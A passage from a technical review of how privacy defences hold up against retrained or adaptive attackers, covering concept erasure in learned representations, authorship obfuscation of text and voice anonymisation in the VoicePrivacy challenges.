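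Kumar and colleagues dispute reading the 2018 result as proof that the classifier's decisions depend on race. A probe can recover race from a representation even if the task classifier never uses it. That distinction matters for fairness, but the privacy risk remains because an attacker reads the representation directly.

### Erasing what a straight line can read

Linear concept erasure has the narrower aim of stopping any linear predictor from recovering the attribute. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced one such method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which is the repeated deletion described above. INLP trains a linear classifier, projects the data onto the directions that classifier does not use, and repeats with a new classifier. One round usually isn't enough, because several directions can each carry part of the attribute. A related method, RLACE, trains a projection against a linear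 adversary.

*LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, if and only if every group has the same average representation. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average representation. With a convex error measure, replacing a group's varied outputs with their average can't increase the expected error. So if all groups share the same average representation, a constant output does at least as well as the predictor.

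The method of the same name reaches this condition in one calculation:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − average of x).

W rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the directions correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all edits that apply a linear map and add a constant, this one changes the data least in mean squared distance. In the four-person example, it keeps m and replaces s with −m, which preserves profession and prevents any attacker from recovering sex.

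A new classifier can usually still find some information about the attribute, because equal averages are a weak condition. If one group's values are −1 and 1 and the other's are −3 and 3, both average zero, so the attribute is linearly guarded. Yet checking whether the absolute value exceeds 2 identifies every person's group. Even a straight cut can sometimes do better than chance. If one group has the values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both averages are again zero, but a cut at zero is right two times in three.

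The guarantee also applies to the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully trained logistic probe must score exactly at chance on those data, so its score there is no evidence of how a probe would score on new data.

They also found a linear leak that appears only within subgroups. Suppose 80% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one, and the erased data keep a score that averages one point higher for a collapsed lung. The diagnosis alone then puts the tube group's average 0.6 points above the other group's. To make the two averages equal, the eraser has to push tube patients 0.6 points below other patients with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use that difference to help predict who has a tube. He and colleagues prove that whenever the task and the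 attribute are associated, an eraser can't keep a linear signal for the task while blocking linear prediction of the attribute both overall and within each diagnosis.

In experiments with LEACE, leakage within subgroups persisted in all four image models tested on celebrity photographs. On real chest X-rays, an attack using only the erased data did worse at predicting chest-tube status than guessing from the diagnosis, but chest-tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

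This may help explain some uneven results on fairness. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) measured the gap between groups in how often a classifier recognises members of each class. On tweets with race labels, INLP cut the gap from 0.267 to 0.196, and RLACE cut it to 0.142. On biographies with gender labels, each cut it only from 0.136 to 0.131. The measure compares people within the same occupation, and equal averages over everyone don't guarantee equality within an occupation.

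### Non-linear erasure in 2026

Methods that aim to stop non-linear attackers have also leaked more than their own tests suggested. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, attacked several earlier methods with a range of non-linear probes and recorded the highest accuracy. Even against the best earlier method, the probes predicted the attribute at 12 to 14 points above chance on representations tuned for the useful task, and at 8 to 12 points above chance on untuned ones.

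Their own method, Obliviator, has no adversary and instead minimises a statistic called HSIC, which in theory is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. Probe accuracy fell close to chance, but performance on the useful task often dropped considerably too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for a method that matches the groups' distributions, with probe accuracy approaching chance as the method kept fewer dimensions.

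The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduced the loss of task accuracy. An encoder compresses a representation into a shorter code, and a decoder rebuilds the original from the code and the true attribute. Since the decoder gets the attribute separately, the code doesn't need to carry it, and an HSIC penalty discourages dependence between the two. On biographies, a new probe guessed gender correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always answering "male". Profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 56% and 61% for two versions of Obliviator.

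They prove that no attack could succeed if reconstruction and independence were both perfect, but training on finite data may not achieve either. They also used their main probe to help choose which random seed to report, picking the one with the best balance of utility and leakage, so the additional probes are more informative. On the mention task with race hidden, where chance is 50.1%, a four-layer neural network scored 52.9%, a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries, scored 56.0%, and a method that looks up the most similar known examples scored 57.3%.

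A new probe can still miss information that an attacker who knows the method would find. Simai and colleagues tested MiMiC, an earlier technique that shifts a language model's internal states from toxic to non-toxic by matching the two groups' averages and spreads. New probes detected the original toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% on unaltered states. But MiMiC can be reversed, and when Simai and colleagues reversed it before training the probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Their replacement method can't be reversed, but probes reached 77.1% accuracy on its output.

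Finally, they tested directly whether their codes were independent of race, using 20 separate samples at each size. The test never detected a dependence with 1,000 mention-task tweets per sample, but it did in 4 of the 20 samples with 2,000 tweets and in 13 of the 20 with 5,000. About one false alarm in 20 would be normal. The remaining leak is small, but an evaluator who used only 1,000 tweets per sample would have missed it.

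## Does a rewrite that hides an author from one model hide them from others?

Attribution classifiers, which pick a text's author from a list of candidates, work because people have stable writing habits, including many they don't notice. Writeprints, a widely used set of style features, turns a document into several hundred numbers, such as the frequency of each letter and of function words like "by" and "that". A classifier learns each candidate's typical numbers from their known documents, then picks the candidate whose numbers best match those of an anonymous document.

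An obfuscator rewrites a text to hide its author. Mutant-X, for example, edits a text until its internal classifier loses confidence. Researchers use two tests to check whether the disguise works more widely. In a transfer test, they try to identify the author with a different classifier, trained only on ordinary writing. In a retraining test, they use a classifier that has trained on disguised text.

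### Transfer to another classifier

Haroon and colleagues ran a transfer test on Mutant-X in 2021. They used passages of about 500 words by 45 writers, divided into groups of five. They gave Mutant-X three internal classifiers in turn and tested its output against eleven attackers. One classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates authors with straight boundaries. Another was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The third was an ensemble of ten SVMs that decided by majority vote, with each SVM limited to 30 randomly chosen features.

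The table shows the share of disguised documents that an attacker assigned to the wrong author, so higher numbers mean better protection. The last column is the average across the ten attackers other than the one inside Mutant-X.

| Classifier inside Mutant-X | SVM attacker | Random forest attacker | Naive Bayes attacker | Logistic regression attacker | Average, own classifier left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
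| SVM | 93.7% | 1.6% | 20.6% | 1.6% | 10.7% |
| Random forest | 26.2% | 28.2% | 18.4% | 5.8% | 21.1% |
| Ensemble | 61.0% | 18.4% | 52.9% | 15.8% | 34.6% |

Text that fooled the SVM 93.7% of the time fooled a random forest 1.6% of the time. A second SVM, from an attribution program called JGAAP, was wrong on only 5% of the documents. This SVM used different features and curved boundaries.

The random forest's 28.2% against itself is low because Haroon and colleagues averaged over freshly trained copies. Training a random forest involves chance, so two copies trained on the same documents differ slightly. These differences were enough for the new copies to identify most of the authors again, even though they had not been trained on any disguised text.

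The classifiers disagreed because they relied on different features. For one of the SVM's boundaries, the most important features were how often the author used "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that". The random forest depended more on spaces, the letter "a", the digit 1, and the words "is" and "had". Mutant-X changed the features its own classifier relied on and left many of the others unchanged.

To fool the ensemble, a rewrite had to mislead most of its ten members, so it had to alter more features. This raised average protection from 10.7% or 21.1% to 34.6%, but the other attackers still named the right author about two times in three. Some of the gain came from the ordinary SVM, an attacker that closely resembled the ensemble's members. The rewrites also preserved slightly less of the original meaning. Their average METEOR score, which measures overlap with the original on a scale from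 0 to 1, was 0.36, compared with 0.40 for the SVM and 0.42 for the random forest.

Ensembles with more varied members transferred worse, though Haroon and colleagues had expected them to transfer better. They argue that disagreement among members lowers an ensemble's confidence even when its answer is right. Mutant-X uses that confidence to choose edits, so it got worse guidance.

They also argued that random feature groups should make the defence harder to train against, because an attacker can't predict which features the ensemble will use. They did not test this, and the argument seems weak. An attacker who trains on the disguised documents doesn't need to know which features the ensemble used, because training will find whichever clues are left.

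### Training on disguised text

The following year, Zhai and colleagues tested retraining with 15 bloggers and 100 posts from each. They trained a random forest on Writeprints features from 80 posts per author and tested it on the other 20. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

They compared Mutant-X with DS-PAN, a program that uses fixed rules to simplify sentences. DS-PAN replaces words, expands or contracts phrases such as "I'm", and removes asides in brackets. It does not check its changes against an attacker as it rewrites. The table shows how often the attacker identified the right author.

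| Attacker trained on | Original posts | DS-PAN posts | Mutant-X posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| DS-PAN posts | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X posts | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Both kinds of disguised post | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Both kinds and originals | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

Mutant-X gave almost no protection against an attacker trained on its output. The drop from 76.7% to 75.7% is three posts out of 300, well within chance variation. The 44.3% result had looked good partly because the attacker used the same kind of classifier and the same features as Mutant-X's internal classifier.

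DS-PAN kept about 8 of its original 26 points of protection, so building a defence without an attacker didn't prevent the loss. It probably held up better than Mutant-X because it changed the text more. Its average METEOR score, which measures similarity to the original text, was 0.38, compared with 0.46 for Mutant-X.

Zhai and colleagues assumed that the attacker in the fourth row had a perfect detector of disguised posts, citing earlier work that recognised obfuscated text with high accuracy. The attacker in the last row needs no detector and does nearly as well, though its accuracy on undisguised posts falls by about ten points.

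Retraining the attacker on output from a different obfuscator than the one used on the post gave mixed results. Accuracy rose by 13 points when the attacker had trained on DS-PAN and the post came from Mutant-X. In the reverse case, accuracy was 48.5%, slightly worse than with no retraining. A new obfuscator may therefore offer some protection until attackers get a copy, which won't take long if the program is public.

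Results also differed widely between authors, which the averages don't show. Retraining on DS-PAN text raised accuracy for one blogger from 45% to 80%, while accuracy for another never exceeded 35%. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar split for language models told to disguise a text. The attacker's performance dropped substantially on average, but the authors fell into two clusters, one of which got much less protection.

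The attacker in this experiment had a list of only 15 candidates, which always included the true author, and had known writing from each of them to run through the obfuscator. Identifying a stranger among thousands of bloggers would be harder.

Researchers who add random noise to text have reached the same view of retraining. Their methods use differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much an output can depend on any one input. They call an attacker trained on ordinary text "static" and one that knows the rewriting method "adaptive". *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) criticised nearly all evaluations for using static attackers, even though an attacker who knows the method can easily produce training data with it. *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) reported that recent studies all found the adaptive attacker stronger. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025)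 uses both kinds to test whether rewritten text still reveals its author or the author's gender.

### Generating the text again

Zhai and colleagues only tested programs that edit an existing text. A language model can write the whole passage again, which might remove clues that word swaps leave behind. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2024), in *TAROT*, tried this with a small GPT-2 model that already knew how to simplify text. They trained it on restaurant and shop reviews with the reward

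R = similarity of meaning + (1 − similarity of authorial style).

A model called LUAR measured the second similarity, which made it the in-loop attacker. LUAR is trained to turn texts by the same author into similar lists of numbers. The evaluation used a different model, DeBERTa, trained to recognise who wrote film reviews, blog posts and academic passages.

TAROT has two versions: TAROT-PPO, which learned directly from the numerical reward, and TAROT-DPO, which learned from pairs of rewrites with one marked as better. On film reviews by 20 authors, DeBERTa identified the right author 99.8% of the time from the originals and 17.3% of the time after TAROT-DPO rewrote them, compared with 5% by chance.

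TAROT-PPO shows that rewarding a model for hiding authors from LUAR does not guarantee better protection from DeBERTa. On film reviews by ten authors, the original simplification model lowered DeBERTa's accuracy to 62.5%, but after PPO training it was 88.9%. DeBERTa identified authors more often after PPO training than before it in three of the six test sets, though some sets were small, so the individual differences are rough.

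TAROT-DPO probably did better on privacy because of how Loiseau and colleagues chose its training pairs. They kept only pairs that differed clearly in authorial style but little in meaning, and always preferred the text further from the author's style. But the rewrites made film reviews by ten authors much harder to classify as positive or negative, with a classifier's accuracy falling from 73.5% to 57.1%. One reviewer had called a story "a tad corny at times". The rewrite dropped the criticism and praised the film's action and humour, which the original never mentioned.

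They then trained new DeBERTa attackers on rewritten text, either alone or mixed equally with originals. On film reviews by ten authors, both kinds of retraining helped attackers identify the author after a program had edited individual words. Retraining mostly didn't help against generated rewrites, but the attacker trained on the mixture did better against TAROT-DPO and against GPT-3.5, which had been told only to hide the author's style. The originals may have helped by giving the attacker clear examples of each author's style.

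Loiseau and colleagues describe TAROT as the first obfuscator shown to resist retrained attackers. That claim is too strong for TAROT-DPO, because an attacker can choose whichever training method works. The results are still better evidence than a transfer test would give, and they suggest that rewriting whole passages removes clues that word swaps leave behind. All the retrained attackers used the same model and settings, so a different kind of model might identify more authors.

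Retraining can help honest users as well as attackers. Sentiment classifiers trained on the generated film reviews did better than the original classifier, so much of the apparent loss of utility came from testing the original on a kind of text it had not been trained on.

### Small edits, tested in 2025

*IDT* (Faustini, Tonni and colleagues, 2025) went back to small edits. Its method hides an attribute such as gender, age or country while trying to preserve something useful, such as the rating a review implies. It trains one model to predict the private attribute and another to predict the useful one. It then finds the words that influence the first prediction but not the second, replaces some of them with similar words, and keeps the version for which the first model is most confident in a wrong prediction.

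A rewrite counted as successful if it made a separate attacker predict the private attribute incorrectly without changing another classifier's prediction of the useful one. The first attacker was a RoBERTa model with the same design as the helpers but trained on different texts. The second was GPT-2.

| Attribute hidden | Success against RoBERTa | Success against GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 61.7% | 39.5% |
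| Gender | 45.4% | 26.2% |
| Age | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| Native language | 44.9% | 42.1% |
| Old or modern style in Shakespeare | 68.1% | 40.2% |

When the attacker's architecture changed, the method lost more than 19 points for country and gender and almost 28 for Shakespeare. Its result for native language hardly changed. It still beat or nearly matched the other word-editing programs against GPT-2, so the transfer problem isn't unique to it.

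Faustini and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to guess the attributes. It identified the country in only 6.1% of the rewritten reviews, while random guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time. On a two-way question about Shakespeare's style, it was right 38.8% of the time. Scores this far below chance suggest that the rewrites misdirect ChatGPT, though Faustini and colleagues take them as evidence that the attributes are hidden. Reversing ChatGPT's answers on the Shakespeare sentences would give the right answer 61% of the time.

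One example shows how this happens. A reviewer wrote about flowers "my sister received", and RoBERTa gave a 97% probability that the writer was a woman. The method changed "sister" to "wife" and "lovely" to "lush", and RoBERTa then gave a 99% probability that the writer was a man. The new sentence also makes a false statement about the writer's life. If the method often makes this swap for women, an attacker trained on its output will learn to give less weight to the word "wife". RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were not trained on that output, so the experiments test whether the defence transfers between models but not whether it withstands retraining.

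### Keeping the style, losing the author

Teachers who want to share student forum posts for research may need a rewrite to keep the students' confusion and informality. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, tried to keep the style of a group of students while hiding the individual. A language model writes five versions of each post, each guided by examples from different students with a similar style. The system averages the five versions, adds random noise to that average, and releases the version closest to the result.

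The rewrites were tested with LUAR, another model of writing style, and a classifier based on traditional style features. In every one of the three datasets, all three identified the true author less easily from the rewrites than from the original posts, though some risk remained. LUAR had no part in choosing the rewrites, so this is a fair test of whether the protection carries over to other models. On posts from a large university, simpler rewriting methods gave better protection but lost more of the students' style.

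This conflict is hard to avoid. Li and colleagues also used one of the three attack models to measure how well rewrites preserved style. They asked students which of two rewrites sounded more like the original author, and counted each choice of their system's version in its favour. The students chose it about two times in three. The same resemblance could help an attacker who has other posts by that person.

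An attacker could also try to restore an author's style by imitating it. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) had language models take turns disguising a text and imitating its author. Disguising usually had the stronger effect, but repeated imitation gradually restored parts of the original style.

### When an account has many posts

Most of these tests use one text at a time, but a real attacker can often read everything an account has posted. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, measured how much this helps the attacker. They took Reddit posts about financial hardship from 250 users and divided each user's posts into two bundles. The attacker had to match the bundles that came from the same person.

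Their system, AAST, summarises each post, has a language model write four new versions, and discards the two closest to the original. It chooses between the remaining two so that LUAR scores a user's two bundles as unlike each other and similar to other users' bundles. They compared it with two earlier obfuscators, JAMDEC and KiP, which treat each post separately.

The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks for LUAR. The attacker gets 1 if the true match comes first in its list, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The table shows the average as a percentage. A random ordering of 250 users would score about 2.4%.

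| Posts per bundle | Original text | KiP | JAMDEC | AAST (with the Phi-4 model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2% | 9.4% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 68.0% | 24.4% | 17.0% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 92.7% | 54.7% | 39.8% |

AAST appears to hide authors perfectly when each bundle contains one post. But LUAR often identifies the author from a bundle of 16, even though AAST selected its rewrites to evade LUAR. Each rewrite retains a little information about the author, and this information accumulates across the bundle.

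An outside attacker that counted short sequences of characters and words scored 13.8% on the same AAST bundles, much worse than LUAR. It was already the weaker attacker on the originals, where it scored only 59.8%. Reporting only the outside attacker would have made the defence look safer than reporting only LUAR, which the defence was tuned against.

For the older obfuscators, JAMDEC and KiP, the choice of outside attacker mattered in the other direction. Ma and colleagues first tested them on blog posts with an existing verifier, a program that decides whether two bundles have the same author. With 16 posts per bundle, its AUC was 0.733 for JAMDEC and 0.853 for KiP, where 0.5 is chance. They then trained a simple verifier on bundles from half the users and tested it on the other half, whose writing it had not seen. Its AUC was 0.940 for JAMDEC and 0.961 for KiP. The training bundles seem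 to have been rewritten ones, which would make this verifier a retrained attacker.

AAST did far better against the new verifier, with an AUC of 0.686. This verifier isn't entirely independent of AAST, although Ma and colleagues call it independent. It compares sequences of three to five characters, and the last step of AAST picks the rewrites that make those sequences differ most between a user's two bundles. AAST was also given the grouping of posts into bundles in advance, and an attacker could group them differently.

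The existing verifier is a cleaner test because it had no such connection to AAST. It too matched AAST's blog bundles less well (AUC 0.712) than those of the other two systems. Ma and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work. A useful attacker would train on AAST's output, using features that AAST's selection step doesn't use, and divide each account's posts at random.

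## How much voice anonymisation survives an attacker trained on anonymised speech?

Voice anonymisation software changes a recording so that the speaker sounds like someone else, while keeping the words and, in recent systems, the emotion. Since 2020, researchers have compared this software in a series of competitions called the VoicePrivacy Challenge. The organisers have repeatedly strengthened the attacker, and protection that looked almost complete has turned out to be partial.

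The attacker uses a speaker verification system, or verifier, a program that decides whether two recordings come from the same person. It turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then scores how similar the two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, it accepts the pair as a match. A *trial* recording is one that a user has anonymised and shared. An *enrolment* recording is a sample of a known person's voice that the attacker already has, perhaps from social media. To identify a user, the attacker compares the trial recording with each candidate's enrolment recordings.

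### The equal error rate

A verifier can wrongly match two different people or miss a real match. Raising the threshold causes fewer false matches but more misses. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match rate equals the miss rate.

Suppose a verifier gives these scores to ten pairs of recordings.

| Pairs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Same speaker | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 |
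| Different speakers | 0.65, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the verifier misses three of the five real matches and accepts no false ones. With a threshold of 0.35, it misses one and accepts three false matches. At 0.55, it misses one and accepts one false match, so both error rates are 20%, which is the EER.

A higher EER means better privacy, up to 50%. If the scores contain no information about the speaker, any threshold accepts the same share of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. A threshold that accepts half of each produces 50% misses and 50% false matches, so the EER is 50%. An EER above 50% means that different-speaker pairs tend to be scored as more similar than same-speaker pairs, and an attacker who reversed the scores would turn an EER of 58% into 42%.

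Unlike AUC, the EER describes a single threshold, and it does not measure the chance of identifying someone. The 2024 challenge's English test set has 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. With an EER of 25%, a verifier would accept about 750 real matches and 5,200 false ones, so only about one in eight accepted pairs would be a real match. The same verifier is more dangerous when the attacker has already narrowed the speaker down to a few people.

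### Three levels of attacker

*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) defines three attackers by how they use the anonymisation software.

| Attacker | Enrolment recordings | Speech used to train the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original | Original |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised | Original |
| Semi-informed | Anonymised | Anonymised |

The semi-informed attacker is a retrained attacker. It knows the software but not which substitute voice the software chose for a particular recording.

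Tomashenko, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative*, tested the main baseline system for the first challenge. The baseline separated a recording into its spoken content, its pitch and a numerical description of the speaker's voice. It replaced that description with an average of voices very different from the speaker's, then synthesised speech from this average and the original content and pitch. The table shows EERs on two collections of read English.

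| Speakers | No anonymisation | Ignorant attacker | Lazy-informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, women | 7.7% | 47.3% | 32.1% |
| LibriSpeech, men | 1.1% | 52.1% | 36.8% |
| VCTK, women | 4.9% | 48.1% | 31.7% |
| VCTK, men | 2.1% | 53.9% | 30.9% |

Including the development recordings, the ignorant attacker's EER ranged from 47% to 58%, which looked like full anonymity. The lazy-informed attacker used the same verifier, but its EER ranged from 26% to 37%. The ignorant attacker compared a disguised voice with an undisguised one, so it could fail even if the disguised voice still contained clues to the speaker. The lazy-informed attacker put the enrolment recordings through the same anonymisation software, which made the two voices comparable. Tomashenko and colleagues concluded that the content and pitch features, which the baseline kept, still carried information about the speaker.

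The lazy-informed attacker still trained its verifier only on original speech. Tomashenko and colleagues noted that an attacker can lower the EER further by anonymising the training speech and retraining the verifier on it, as the semi-informed attacker does.

*Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of retraining the attacker from that of anonymising the enrolment recordings. Its anonymiser replaces each short slice of speech with the nearest entry in a fixed list, or codebook, of sound patterns. Some versions were also trained with a speaker classifier connected by gradient reversal, the technique from Elazar and Goldberg's experiment.

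| Codebook entries | Speaker classifier in the loop | Word error rate | EER, lazy-informed | EER, semi-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | No | 11.4% | 22.2% | 12.0% |
| 2,048 | Yes | 105.5% | 33.5% | 19.5% |
| 65,536 | No | 2.6% | 21.2% | 11.4% |
| 65,536 | Yes | 62.5% | 26.6% | 13.7% |

Retraining the attacker cut the EER by 42% to 49% in every row. The word error rate, which measures a transcription program's mistakes, can exceed 100% because the program may insert words nobody spoke. With the smaller codebook, the in-loop classifier made speech unintelligible, yet the retrained attacker's EER was still only 19.5%.

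Another version with the larger codebook reached 46.2%, a nearly perfect score, against the lazy-informed attacker. Nobody knows how much of that protection would survive the semi-informed attacker, because that attacker's training broke down numerically. The speech this version produced was also unintelligible to the transcription program.

### From the 2024 challenge to the Attacker Challenge

The 2022 and 2024 challenges used only the semi-informed attacker. In 2024, 13 teams entered 36 systems. For each system, the organisers trained a verifier on 104,014 anonymised recordings of 921 speakers. The EER was 4.6% on unprotected speech, and six systems raised it to at least 40%.

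The highest figure, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read the text, which discards almost everything except the words. A program for recognising four emotions averaged 71% on the original recordings and 30.6% on the anonymised ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The attacker was retrained on each system's anonymised speech, but teams could also tune their systems against it. They used the organisers' scripts to train and run it themselves, so they could see their scores before entering. The organisers ranked systems by utility within privacy categories. The strictest category required an EER of at least 40%, so a team had good reason to exceed 40% only slightly. Two of the six systems had settings that traded privacy for utility, and they scored 40.4% and 41.3%.

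After the 2024 challenge, the organisers invited teams to attack some of the anonymisers. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, report that 11 teams submitted 55 sets of results against seven systems. Three were baselines, and the other four were among the six that had reached 40%. The attackers received original and anonymised enrolment recordings, training data, a description of each system and, where available, its software.

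The best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative fall of 25% to 44%. Picking the best of many attackers slightly exaggerates their strength, just as picking the best of several rewrites exaggerates privacy, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the fall. If the 997 same-speaker pairs were independent, the sampling error near an EER of 25% would be about 1.4 points. The real error is larger because the pairs involve only 29 enrolled speakers.

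The stronger attackers also changed the ranking of the systems, so anyone who chose an anonymiser by its 2024 score might have passed over a safer one.

The organisers have published conflicting figures for how much protection remained. The 2025 paper reports figures above 25% for the best systems. In their January 2026 report on the 2024 challenge, Tomashenko and colleagues give at least 20% in the discussion, but write in the conclusion that attacks brought four systems from at least 40% to less than 20%.

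The last figure, "less than 20%", doesn't fit the others and is probably a slip. A system that started at 40% would end at 22% if it lost 18 points, or at 22.4% if it lost 44% of its starting value, so none of the four could have fallen below 20%. One of the baselines, B4, could have, because it started at about 30% and a 44% cut would have taken it to about 17%. The other two figures are compatible, because 25% refers to the best systems and 20% is the lower limit of a ranking category.

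### Why a retrained attacker can still be weak

The standard attacker of 2024 was trained on plenty of anonymised speech but no other speech. Its design was fixed, and its settings were not tuned for each system. One team produced the best attack on six of the seven systems by taking a verifier already trained on other speech and adapting it to the anonymised recordings, training only a small number of additional weights. This probably helped because the verifier had already learned many ways in which voices differ and only had to learn which ones survived anonymisation.

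Poor generalisation can also make a defence look strong. An attacker may learn to tell its 921 training speakers apart by cues that don't work for new people. Its EER on the test speakers will then be high, even if another attacker could find more reliable cues in the same recordings. *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025) reports evaluations overestimating protection by up to 74% in relative terms. It also introduces a check for untrustworthy evaluations, which detected every case of overestimation in the study.

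The standard attacker also used only a conventional summary of the energy at different sound frequencies. Tomashenko and colleagues cite studies in which the timing of speech sounds and other cues besides the tone of the voice revealed the speaker after anonymisation. An anonymiser that replaces the voice but keeps the rhythm leaves those timing cues available to an attacker.

The words can also help an attacker identify a speaker. The test recordings come from audiobooks, so two recordings by the same reader may share a subject or a character's name. One entry in the Attacker Challenge trained only on text, though it broke the rules by using an undeclared language model. If such an attack succeeded, it would be partly because the recordings are audiobooks. But people also have favourite subjects and phrases in ordinary conversation, and a voice anonymiser is supposed to leave the words unchanged.

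EER is an average, so it can be high even when some people are at high risk from a strong attacker. Suppose an attacker matches 40% of recordings perfectly and can only guess about the rest. It is wrong on half of the rest, so its EER is 30%, even though 40% of recordings have no protection. One of the 2024 systems, T8-5, could produce this pattern. For each recording, it chooses at random between the transcribe-and-read method and a voice conversion method, using voice conversion about 40% of the time. Voice conversion systems of that kind usually had an EER of no more than 10% on their own, but T8-5 scored 41.3%.

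Averaging can also hide differences between groups. Another 2024 system had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, which averaged to 27%. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) instead ranks speakers by similarity and uses the true speaker's rank to measure, in bits, how much an attacker learns about the speaker's identity. On systems from the 2024 challenge, this measure revealed leaks that the EER had missed.

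### The 2026 attacker

For the 2026 challenge, the organisers built a stronger standard attacker. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that they combined a verifier with WavLM, a speech model already trained on 94,000 hours of audio. They trained both on about 9,000 hours of speech that several voice conversion programs had altered, then trained the attacker on the output of the anonymiser under test. Most anonymisers use voice conversion, so the attacker had already learned what such programs tend to leave behind.

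Two of the older baselines did much worse than in 2024. B4's EER fell from 30.3% to 14.3%, and B5, which had been the most private baseline in 2024, fell from 34.3% to 21.3%.

The new attacker may not account for the whole fall, because the organisers also changed the test. The 2024 test compared only speakers of the same sex. The 2026 test adds pairs of one man and one woman, which make up about half of the different-speaker pairs and are usually easier to tell apart.

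By a rough calculation, adding the new pairs would have lowered the 2024 attacker's EER to about 21% for B4 and 24% for B5, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width and that attacker would never have confused a man with a woman. In that extreme case, the stronger attacker would be responsible for only about 6 points of B4's fall and 2 of B5's. The stronger attacker's real contribution is probably larger, since anonymisation can make men and women harder to tell apart.

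After teams had submitted their systems, the organisers also fixed a bug in how the evaluation software's verifier scaled its descriptions of voices, and updated the list of pairs. According to Schneider and colleagues, these changes lowered B4's EER again, to 11.1%, and B5's to 17.1%. Unprotected speech scored 3.4%, so B4 still makes speakers harder to recognise, but it has dropped from the second-strictest privacy category in 2024 to the least strict.

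### Spoiling the recordings used for comparison

In *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, Panariello, Bai and colleagues (October 2026) alter the ordinary recordings that an attacker might use for enrolment and leave the anonymised ones unchanged. Before posting a video, for example, a user would add faint noise to the speech. People could still recognise the voice, but an attacker who put the recording through the anonymiser would get badly garbled speech.

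The noise is designed to disrupt the anonymiser, so the designer doesn't need to know which verifier the attacker will use. B5, like the system from Schneider and colleagues, matches each slice of speech to an entry in a codebook. The defence adjusts the noise to push each slice's numerical description as far as possible from its original value, so that B5 picks the wrong entry. It stops when 95% of the entries have changed or after 700 steps. The same method works on B4, which has a similar matching stage.

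The table shows EERs under the 2024 and 2026 attackers, before the organisers' bug fix. The parameter ε limits how much noise the defence can add.

| Noise limit ε | B4, 2024 attacker | B4, 2026 attacker | B5, 2024 attacker | B5, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 30.3% | 14.3% | 34.3% | 21.3% |
| 0.05 | 36.6% | 20.0% | 35.8% | 26.3% |
| 0.1 | 41.2% | 30.6% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
| 0.3 | 46.7% | 44.5% | 45.2% | 47.4% |
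| Unlimited | 47.5% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 46.6% |

With a limit of 0.3 or more, the EER was near 45% under both attackers. For B5, the noise barely affected the usefulness of the ordinary recordings, raising the word error rate from 1.9% to 2.2% at a limit of 0.3. For B4, the word error rate rose to 7.0% at the same limit and to 29.6% with unlimited noise, though a different transcription program had an error rate of only 6.6% on the unlimited version.

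Panariello and colleagues acknowledge that the method works by weakening the attacker. The anonymised recordings contain as much information about the speaker as before. Someone with an unprotected recording of the speaker, such as an old voice message or a video that a friend posted, could still attack B4 with an EER of about 14%.

They also used B4 and the 2026 attacker to test what happens when attackers know about the noise and try to remove it. When the attacker added a little random noise, the EER fell to between 20% and 22%, whatever limit the defence had used. AudioPure, a program that cleans audio with a generative model, had about the same effect. Panariello and colleagues emphasise that these figures are still above 14.3%. But at a limit of 0.3 the defence had raised the EER by about 30 points, and these simple countermeasures removed roughly three-quarters of that gain.

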